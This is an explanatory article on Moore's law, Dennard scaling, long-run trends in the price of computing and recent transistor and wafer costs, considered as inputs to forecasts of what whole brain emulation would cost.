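# Moore's law, the falling cost of computing, and the price of simulating a human mind

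## What does Moore's law say, and how does it differ from the cost of computing?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. Gordon Moore first described the trend in 1965, when he was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, and he later co-founded Intel. The cost of computing is the cost of buying and running the hardware needed for a given amount of calculation. The two improved together for roughly forty years, so closely that many people called both "Moore's law", and some still do. This has been misleading since the mid-2000s, because shrinking transistors no longer improves speed and energy use as much as it once did.

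Forecasts of what it would cost to simulate a human mind rely heavily on these trends. They usually concern whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, not only its outward behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the author's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Forecasters have used hardware trends to price an emulation because the calculation looks simple. They estimate how many operations per second the model needs, look up what that speed costs now, and extend the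 price trend until somebody could afford it. Better hardware changes only the cost of each operation, because the number of operations needed depends on the biology and the level of detail.

### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the kind that computer chips use, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others, the source and the drain. A handful of transistors can carry out a logical step such as "and" or "not", and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon.

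Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. (A component could be a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor, as he explained in his *1995 SPIE Speech*.) Adding components to a simple circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Past some point, though, so many of the finished chips are defective and have to be discarded that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component was lowest at about ten components in 1962 and at 50 in 1965. Moore expected this number to double every year, reaching about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast, which came from a line he had drawn through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

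Moore's original statement concerned the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, but he expected the count and the cost to change at different rates. Between 1965 and 1970, he expected the count to rise twentyfold and the cost per component to fall tenfold. On those figures, the count would double every 14 months, the cost of a component would halve every 18 months, and the most economical chip of 1970 would cost twice as much as that of 1965.

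Ten years later, Moore (1975) changed the measure. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* plotted the component count of the most complex chips on the market, whether or not they were the cheapest per component. That count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He argued that chips could keep growing and lines could keep shrinking, but that little wasted space remained, so cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He also noted that the cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold" since 1959, a much smaller change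 than the 65,000-fold growth in component count.

Popular accounts often give 18 months instead. That figure comes from a separate claim about overall chip performance, which LessWrong's *Moore's law* credits to Intel executive David House. The same confusion appears in the technical literature. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, an article on the limits of processor design, describes Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months.

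### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, not how fast they switch. For three decades, the gains in speed came from a second regularity called Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of κ, including the thickness of its insulating layer, and cut the voltage by the same factor. The current also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so the power each circuit uses falls by κ². The circuit's area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same. The switching delay falls by κ. A chip of the same size can therefore hold more transistors, and switch them faster, without getting hotter.

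Each new generation of chips typically had a κ of about 1.4. Transistors became 30% shorter and narrower, which halved their area, and they ran about 40% faster on half the power. Dennard's group tested the theory with a larger κ of 5 and found that the small transistor's current curves nearly matched the large one's after dividing the large one's voltages and currents by five.

Leakage did not scale as a transistor's other properties did. A transistor that is "off" still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage, the level at which the switch turns on. This hardly mattered while thresholds were high. By the mid-2000s, when manufacturers reached the generation they call 90 nanometers, leakage had become a large part of power consumption, voltages could not fall much further, and the insulating layer was nearing the thinnest that physics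 allows. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* attributes the end of Dennard scaling to these limits and adds that the original theory had not considered them. The 1974 paper did give leakage some attention, however, warning that this behavior "does not scale as desired" and raising a concern about its effect on memory chips.

Transistors kept shrinking anyway. According to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, processor frequency has had a practical ceiling of around 4 GHz, or four billion cycles a second, since 2006. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add more processor cores working side by side. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling the accumulated heat would have stopped Moore's law long ago. The argument is persuasive for the decades in which each generation ran faster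 than the last, but less so for the years afterwards, when transistor counts kept doubling and designers limited the heat by holding down the clock speed or leaving part of the chip switched off.

*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* forecast how much this could limit speed. Its model followed five chip generations over the ten years from 2008, enough for 32 times as many transistors on a chip of fixed size and power. It predicted that a set of highly parallel programs would run 7.9 times faster under optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times faster under conservative ones. The model covered general-purpose cores, so its results don't carry over to chips built around one kind of arithmetic, but it shows that transistor counts can keep doubling while speed rises by only a fraction of what it once did.

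### From transistors to the price of a calculation

The usual unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored in a form of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent, and an operation is typically one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip released in August 2025, has a rated speed of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and economics.

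A number format, such as 32-bit, fixes how many bits represent each number, commonly 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4. Epoch AI notes that longer formats are more precise but need more storage and computation, and that AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. A chip can therefore have a much higher rated speed with no more transistors if it uses less precise arithmetic. That speed would help simulate a brain only if the model could tolerate the lower precision. Rated speeds are also maximums, and the share that a real program reaches depends on how quickly data arrive from memory and other chips.

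With these units the link between Moore's law and price comes down to one division:

**cost per FLOP/s = cost per transistor ÷ FLOP/s that each transistor delivers**

Moore's law describes density, which appears on neither side. Higher density can lower the cost per transistor if a piece of silicon costs about the same to process however many transistors it holds. Dennard scaling used to raise the speed per transistor at the same time. The invented chips below, all of the same area, show what happens when higher density no longer brings lower cost or higher speed per transistor.

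| Invented chip | Transistors | Cost to make | Cost per billion transistors | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Cost per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 billion | $1,000 | $100 | 10 | $100 |
| Same density, cheaper factory, better circuit design | 10 billion | $500 | $50 | 20 | $25 |
| Double density, silicon twice as expensive to process | 20 billion | $2,000 | $100 | 20 | $100 |
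| Double density at no extra cost, but heat keeps half the transistors idle | 20 billion | $1,000 | $50 | 10 | $100 |

In the second row, computing becomes four times cheaper without any progress in Moore's law. In the third and fourth, Moore's law continues for a full generation, but computing gets no cheaper. The fourth row is easier to misread because transistors do get cheaper there, so anyone who tracked only their price would report progress.

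A working machine needs much more than arithmetic circuits. For the AI chips of four large designers in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that memory made up 63% of the component cost of producing a chip, packaging 15%, and the logic dies, which do the calculating, only 13%. The chips are in turn only part of the cost of computing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put AI chips at 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for training large models, the rest of the server at 29%, the network between servers at 17% and energy at 9%. Multiplying the logic dies' share by the chips' share, though the two come from different years, suggests that making the logic dies free, but no faster, would cut the total by at most about 6%. Better logic lowers costs mainly by making each machine faster, so that the same memory, cables and building support more operations.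 Brain models may gain less from this than AI does. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain.

A chip's price also includes the seller's margin, which has no fixed relation to technology. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and sells for $4,000, a rival that forces the price down to $2,000 halves the cost of computing with it, without any change to the chip. Comparisons between chips often mix manufacturing costs with selling prices. In its data on price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys, Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much speed per dollar as the average chip bought in late 2025,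 but Epoch AI warns that the gap would be smaller for an outside buyer.

Finally, measuring the cost of computing requires converting a machine's purchase price into an annual cost. A one-gigawatt AI data center needs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's underlying model multiplies each capital cost by a factor that reflects how long the equipment lasts and what the money could have earned elsewhere, then adds the operating costs. For servers the factor is 0.24, so $100 of servers costs $24 a year. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is only about $0.6 billion, on the model's assumptions about price and use. The lifespan of the computing equipment matters far more. With the same chips, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts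 seven.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine costs $10,000 a year in total, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs a certain brain model at 40% of that peak. If the model needs 10^16 FLOP/s continuously, it takes 25 machines and costs $250,000 a year. If the program reaches only 4% of peak, the same model on the same chips costs $2.5 million a year. If neuroscientists decide that the model needs ten times the detail, the cost also rises tenfold, but this time because the model requires more computation.

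### Converting between growth rates

Writers on computing costs quote doubling times, yearly percentages and years per factor of ten (an order of magnitude) more or less interchangeably. If speed per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, then

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)** and **years per factor of ten = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second is always 3.32 times the first. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 is growth of 49% a year after inflation, which gives a doubling in 1.7 years and a factor of ten in 5.8. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, or from 7.5 years per factor of ten down to 4.5. To keep shorter number formats from inflating the trend, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that halves the bits and doubles the operations scores the same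 as before.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Yearly fall in price | Years per factor of ten | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 50% | 3.3 | about 1,000,000× |
| 1.7 years | 49% | 33% | 5.8 | about 2,900× |
| 2 years | 41% | 29% | 6.6 | about 1,000× |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 24% | 8.3 | about 260× |
| 5 years | 15% | 13% | 16.6 | 16× |

The third column is easy to misread because 49% more speed per dollar makes a given speed 33% cheaper, not 49%. It is also a mistake to read the two-year row as Moore's law and apply it directly to prices. In a study of graphics processors, the type of chip that does much of the world's AI work, Epoch AI compared Moore's law with several price trends by treating it as a doubling of FLOP/s, but warned that the law concerns the density of circuits. Small differences between rows grow large over the periods that brain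 forecasts cover. If an emulation cost a thousand times too much today, steady growth at 49% a year would close the gap in about 17 years, a two-year doubling in 20, and a five-year doubling in 50.

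## Did computing get cheaper before there were chips?

Projecting any of these growth rates forward assumes that something will keep lowering the price of computing. If the price falls because transistors shrink, the trend should fade when they stop shrinking. Some forecasters believe the trend has a deeper cause, because calculation was already getting cheaper when computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes. Prices did fall in the twenty years before Moore's 1965 article, but before the Second World War they fell slowly, if at all.

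### Clerks and computers on one scale

The longest price series starts with clerks who had only pencil and paper. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, including mechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube and transistor computers, and microprocessors. He set the scale so that manual calculation equals one. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has one unit of computer power. One of his measures, which the roboticist Hans Moravec devised, divides the information in a typical operation by the time the operation takes:

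**computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]**

Times are in seconds, and memory and word length (the size of the numbers the device handles) are in bits. The clerk works with five-digit numbers, or 16.6 bits, and has a memory of one digit, or 3.3 bits. The numerator is then 16.0 and the average time is 16.1 seconds, so the clerk scores almost exactly one.

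No single measure suits every machine. Until the war nearly all commercial calculators could only add, so Nordhaus compared their addition times and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For computers from the war until about 1975, he used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time spent on input and output. Knight based his mix of operations on 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, according to an earlier draft of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002). For later machines Nordhaus used scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs. One used around 2000 included programs for chess and quantum chromodynamics.

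Linking such different tests could let errors build up over a trillionfold change. As a check, a colleague ran simple additions and multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index. The difference is negligible on this scale, but the check covers only arithmetic.

To calculate the cost of computing, Nordhaus spread each machine's purchase price over its working life, using a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. Between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion times. Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, the measure of price-performance, rose about 7 trillion times, and speed per hour's wages rose about 73 trillion times. The last figure is larger because wages rose faster than other prices. The study's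 abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

### Small gains, then a break in the 1940s

Little of this gain came before the war. Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk paid $8 a week needed nine minutes to list and add some figures by hand, and a minute and a half with its machine. Later calculators brought little further improvement. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. In 2006 dollars, the same amount of computing power cost $458 with manual calculation and $92 with the median device of 1900–1939, a fivefold improvement.

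A statistical test dated the change of pace to 1944, though it could not rule out neighboring years. Nordhaus then estimated a separate rate for each decade after the war. His rates are logarithmic, and the table shows them as ordinary yearly falls.

| Period | Yearly fall in the price of computing | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, not distinguishable from zero | – |
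| 1945–1955 | 36% | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 3.8 |

At these rates, the price of computing fell about 6,400-fold in the twenty years before Moore's article, mostly on machines built from vacuum tubes and then from separate transistors. It fell only about 330-fold in the first twenty years of Moore's law. The rapid fall in price therefore began before Moore's law and did not at first speed up under it.

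The years before 1945 are harder to judge. Nordhaus gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three. An error that large could change the pre-war rate a good deal but could not remove the break. Even a fifteenfold gain before the war, three times the estimate, would average only about 3% a year over 90 years.

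The uneven pace after the war is also hard to explain. Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown. He could not settle its timing either, because comparing the median machines of each decade gives somewhat different dates. The fast growth after 1985 is also puzzling, because computers improved faster than chips gained transistors. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. He took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months. With a two-year doubling, the gap would be roughly 29 points.

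The measured fall in price also depends on what is being priced. Two academic studies found that personal computer prices fell by 37% or 38% a year in the 1990s, while Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by 57.5% a year over a similar period. One reason for the gap is that disk drives, cases and software got cheaper more slowly than processors. In one Dell computer of late 2005, the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 price. Even measured gains in speed vary with the benchmark. Two benchmarks run on the same 30 machines over the same 11 months showed improvements of 38% and 24% a year.

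### Do other datasets agree?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom needed a price trend to estimate when brain emulation might become affordable, so in an appendix to *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) they fitted curves to prices and speeds that John McCallum had compiled. Speed per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) when measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and every 7.7 years (interval 6.5 to 9.2) when measured in floating-point operations on the standard LINPACK test.

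An instruction can be any basic step, such as moving a number from one place to another, and need not be arithmetic. Over twenty years, the rate for instructions gives a factor of about 3,700, and the rate for floating-point arithmetic gives 400. Brain models consist largely of arithmetic, so the slower rate is more relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom also call MIPS unreliable for programs heavy in numerical work. The floating-point data are noisier, however, because fewer people ran that test.

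Sandberg and Bostrom also found that the pace varied. When they fitted the MIPS data in 20-year stretches, the time for a tenfold improvement clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Progress was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, and they suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors may have lowered the figures. If so, the slowdown partly reflects which machines were on sale, and buyers who wanted the most calculation for their money would have seen less of a slowdown. When computers were grouped by price, the time for a tenfold improvement ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest machines improved fastest.

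Koh and Magee, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a broader approach, tracking what a technology does for its user regardless of the parts it contains. For information technology, they measured the performance of storage, transmission and calculation, both in absolute terms and per dollar. Most of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They found that these measures improved by 19% to 37% a year. They kept only the machines that set a record, which avoids the home-computer problem but means the series can never fall.

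That choice may help explain why estimates for the years before the war disagree. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that speed per dollar grew tenfold about every 20 years before the 1940s in Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension of Koh and Magee's data, but shrank in an early version of Nordhaus's study. Either way, progress was several times slower than after the war.

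The datasets agree much better on the post-war decades, at 5 to 5.6 years per factor of ten for MIPS or something close to it. But they are not independent, so the agreement mainly shows that different analysts got similar answers from much the same machines. AI Impacts reports that Koh and Magee took most of their computing data from Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber then built on Koh and Magee. Nordhaus also started from Moravec's list. *The Progress of Computing* explains that he found it poorly documented and wrong in places, and set about checking every entry against original sources. McCallum's data, which Sandberg and Bostrom used, do not appear to come directly from Moravec. But the 2007 version of Nordhaus's study relies on McCallum for many machines up to 2003, so it overlaps with Sandberg and Bostrom's data.

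### Does a new technology always take over?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil attributes the long fall in the price of computing to a succession of technologies. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) summarizes his view that electromechanical, relay and vacuum-tube machines were on the same path of improvement as integrated circuits, and that the pace has been rising. According to *Transcending Moore's Law* (Jurvetson, 2009), any one technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures, but the overall trend continues because another has started to improve. If transistors stop shrinking, this theory predicts that another way of computing will take over and the price will keep falling at least as fast.

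The dates in Nordhaus's study fit the idea reasonably well. Vacuum-tube computers span 1942 to 1961, transistor computers span 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors begin in 1971. Each new technology was in use for years before the previous one disappeared. Sandberg and Bostrom argue from the same history that there is no strong reason to expect the next change of basic principle to break the trend, since computing has already survived several.

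But there have been very few such changes. Since rapid progress began, computers have gone from relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to microprocessors. The last change kept the transistor as the switch and put many of them on one chip. Three successes are weak evidence about the odds of a fourth, since even if each change had only a 50% chance of working, all three would succeed one time in eight. The theory also fits the fastest period poorly. Nordhaus points out that the huge gains of the three decades before his study came from improving one underlying technology, the microprocessor, with a stored-program design that dates from 1946.

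Sources also disagree about how smooth the trend was. Jurvetson writes that depressions and world wars made no meaningful difference to it, but Nordhaus found a sharp break in the middle of World War II. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested several possible growth curves on Koh and Magee's data and rejected a constant growth rate for all six measures. Two constant rates with a break between them fitted better, as did curves on which growth keeps speeding up. The differences among these were too small to show which fitted best, and Kurzweil's preferred curve, on which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, came a close third.

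These curves are close together in the past but diverge widely in the future. One of them reaches infinite speed on a particular date, which is impossible, so any trend that followed it would have to depart from it before then. Choosing where to put breaks can also bias the results. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". For this reason they let an algorithm place their breaks, and they declined to interpret them as technological revolutions.

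### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

A second explanation says nothing about which device does the computing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an airplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. The experience curve, or Wright's law, generalizes this:

**unit cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)**

where A and b are constants for each product. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. The usual interpretation is that people learn by doing, and cumulative production stands in for how much they have done.

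In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with several other formulas, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer. One of the other formulas assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The paper calls this "Moore's law", although it concerns cost and applies to any product. The researchers repeatedly picked a past date, fitted each formula to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, and the fixed yearly fall was only slightly less so. The difference in how quickly their errors grew was on the border of statistical significance.

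Simple algebra explains the near-tie. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−mt), where t is time in years, and that cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t gives

**cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/g)**

which is Wright's law with b = m/g. So while production grows exponentially, a fixed yearly fall looks exactly like an experience curve, and the data cannot show which of them is the cause. Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same pattern with 51 products. They add that experience curves could outperform a fixed yearly fall if production growth varied a lot from year to year, which it rarely does.

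The experience curve and a fixed yearly fall in cost would soon give different predictions if production stopped growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cumulative production has been doubling every two years and that each doubling halves the cost. If annual production then stayed at its current level, the next three doublings would take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years. Over twenty years, the experience curve would predict about an eightfold fall in cost, while the fixed yearly fall would predict about a thousandfold one.

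American military production in the Second World War provides a rare test of whether experience or the passage of time lowers costs, because output rose steeply and then fell. Demand came from the war, so falling prices could hardly have caused the rise in output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concluded that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Aircraft and munitions differ greatly from chips, but the result makes it hard to believe that either factor alone explains falling costs everywhere.

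The experience curve predicts that computing can keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, provided that production keeps growing fast enough. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought production had plenty of room to grow, since only about 15% of people owned a computer. They expected larger sales to keep lowering prices, though more slowly, even if processors stopped getting faster.

But shrinking transistors was itself a major source of growth in production. Without it, doubling annual transistor output means processing about twice as much silicon. Output that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty, which no industry can sustain indefinitely. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so falling prices may have caused some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues set this problem aside, and they also cite research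 on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially when experience did not grow exponentially.

### How much research did the trend need?

Learning by doing leaves out the people whose full-time job was to improve the chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the effective number of these researchers by dividing the research spending of semiconductor companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. By 2014, each researcher therefore added about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

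On this account, companies kept Moore's law steady by doubling their research effort roughly every ten years. Factories also became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip plant was doubling every three years. Companies could afford the research and the factories because they were selling to a much larger market.

If transistors stop shrinking, the same engineers can work on circuit design, packaging or cheaper manufacturing, and the price of computing can keep falling. Bloom and his co-authors' finding suggests that the fall would slow unless research kept expanding, since each of those fields would presumably use up its easier ideas too. It also means the trend could slow well before transistors reach any physical limit, because companies decide the next improvement costs too much.

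The 18-fold figure probably overstates how much harder the work became. Chip companies also paid for research into lower power consumption and new kinds of processor, and a count of transistors reflects neither. But only a very large overcount would change the conclusion. Even if only a third of the extra effort had gone into density, the number of researchers on that problem would have risen more than sixfold for the same yearly growth. Research effort cannot keep doubling every decade, because the number of people who could do the work does not grow nearly that fast.

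## Are transistors still getting cheaper, and does the price of computing follow them?

The cost of a transistor fell about sixfold in the ten years to 2014 but by less than a third in the next six, and it may have risen since. Computing has kept getting cheaper anyway, mainly because chip designers have found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Estimates of the yearly gain in speed per dollar range from 3% to 49%. Most of that spread arises because the studies count different chips, kinds of arithmetic and prices.

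### What a transistor costs

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Companies that design chips but own no factories pay by the wafer. The largest contract manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes Nvidia's AI chips. It names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length in nanometers, such as 28 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer process, but the number no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor.

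Wafer price and density together determine what a transistor costs:

**cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (transistors per square millimeter × wafer area)**

A new generation makes transistors cheaper only if density rises by a larger factor than the wafer price. TSMC does not publish its prices, but HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* repeats estimates by Tom's Hardware. These range from $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004 to $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer in 2020. The table combines four of these prices with the transistor counts and areas of Nvidia data-center chips.

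| Generation | Wafer price | Nvidia chip | Transistors per mm² | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $2,000 (2004) | C870: 0.68 billion on 484 mm² | 1.4 million | $20 |
| 28 nm | $3,000 (2014) | M40: 8 billion on 601 mm² | 13 million | $3.20 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 (2018) | A100: 54 billion on 826 mm² | 66 million | $2.20 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 (2020) | H100: 80 billion on 814 mm² | 98 million | $2.30 |

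These costs are not adjusted for inflation. They are also calculated as if the whole wafer ended up in working chips, so the true costs are higher. The cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year up to 2014 and about 5% a year from then until 2020. It rose slightly in the last step, from 7 nm to 5 nm, because the wafer price rose by 60% and the density of Nvidia's chips by only 50%.

Some writers say the fall ended earlier. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade, and Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* dates the reversal to the 28 nm generation. The table shows a further fall of about a third between 28 nm and 7 nm, but that figure depends on rough price estimates. If a 28 nm wafer cost $2,000 in 2014, the cost per transistor did not fall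 at all between those generations. Either way, nothing close to the previous decade's sixfold drop happened again.

Reported wafer prices for the two newest generations conflict. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays two reports. In one, a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer $30,000 or more. In the other, a 3 nm wafer costs $25,000–27,000 and a 2 nm wafer roughly $30,000. According to Live in the Future, 2 nm chips fit 15–23% more transistors in the same area than 3 nm chips, and TSMC claims a gain at the low end of that range. At the first set of prices, a 2 nm transistor costs 22–30% more than a 3 nm one. At the second, it costs between 10% less and 4% more. PhoneArena argues that the cost per transistor would not rise if the wafer price went up by well under 50%, but with these density gains, the wafer price can rise by only 15–23% before a transistor costs more.

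Comparing 2 nm directly with 5 nm avoids the disputed 3 nm price. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a 2 nm wafer at about twice the price of a 5 nm one, and the estimates above give a ratio of 1.9. TSMC has claimed that a typical whole chip is about 30% denser at 3 nm than at 5 nm. Combined with the gain from 3 nm to 2 nm, that makes a 2 nm chip 50–60% denser than a 5 nm one. A 2 nm transistor therefore costs roughly 17–34% more than a 5 nm transistor did in 2020. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the next five years, so the cost has hardly changed after inflation.

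Density can also improve within a generation. Nvidia makes its Blackwell chips on a refined version of the process it used for the H100, and each chip has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 104 billion transistors apiece. Manufacturing equipment can print dies of at most about 860 mm², so these dies must be at least 23% denser than the H100. If the wafer price rose by less than that, transistors got cheaper without a new generation.

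When the price of an existing process rises, the cost per transistor rises by the same percentage, because density stays the same. TrendForce relays a report of single-digit percentage rises in 2026 for TSMC's 3 nm to 7 nm processes. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report of a further 5–10% rise in 2027, which would also cover processes as old as 28 nm. The reasons given include costlier materials and equipment and the expense of building factories abroad. Customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips would pay another 10–15%, according to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026). TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that by November, contract manufacturers were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%.

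Part of this increase reflects scarcity, which could ease. TrendForce, cited by TechSpot, says demand for AI and servers is keeping capacity tight. A wafer's price also includes the manufacturer's profit, so the cost of making a transistor may still be falling even though its price is not. Competition would show how far prices could fall. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus, a new manufacturer, plans to sell 2 nm-class wafers for around $20,000 in 2027. If Rapidus matched TSMC's density at that price, its transistors would cost about a fifth less than 5 nm transistors did in 2020.

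Leading-edge wafers are only part of the market. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes an index by the economist David Byrne and co-authors that measures the industry's output by counting transistors on many types of chip. The index shows a milder slowdown since the late 2000s than the official statistics, which suggests that the average transistor kept getting cheaper for longer than the official price index implies. Transistors at the leading edge, where AI chips are made, could still have stopped getting cheaper.

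### How fast has computing become cheaper?

In the 2010s, the price of computing fell slowly by historical standards. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* compared the peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices of graphics processors (GPUs) released up to 2017. The most speed a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter century. A second estimate, based on scores and current prices from the benchmarking website Passmark, was 12 years. AI Impacts had trouble finding consistent data, and warned that its researchers had mainly looked for errors when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favor what they expected to find.

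Coyle and Hampton, economists at the University of Cambridge, found a similar pace for GPUs and a much slower one for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most programs. They measured CPUs with benchmarks drawn from real applications. The cost of computing on a CPU fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. On GPUs it fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year afterwards.

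Their paper gives much smaller numbers, such as 8.1% a year for GPUs after 2015, because it reports changes in base-10 logarithms, multiplied by 100. If 8.1% were an ordinary percentage, a tenfold fall in price would take 27 years, but it actually takes about 12. The CPU figure for 2015–2022 averages four benchmarks. The cost rose by 15% a year on one of them, which times single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, and fell by an average of about 9% a year on the other three.

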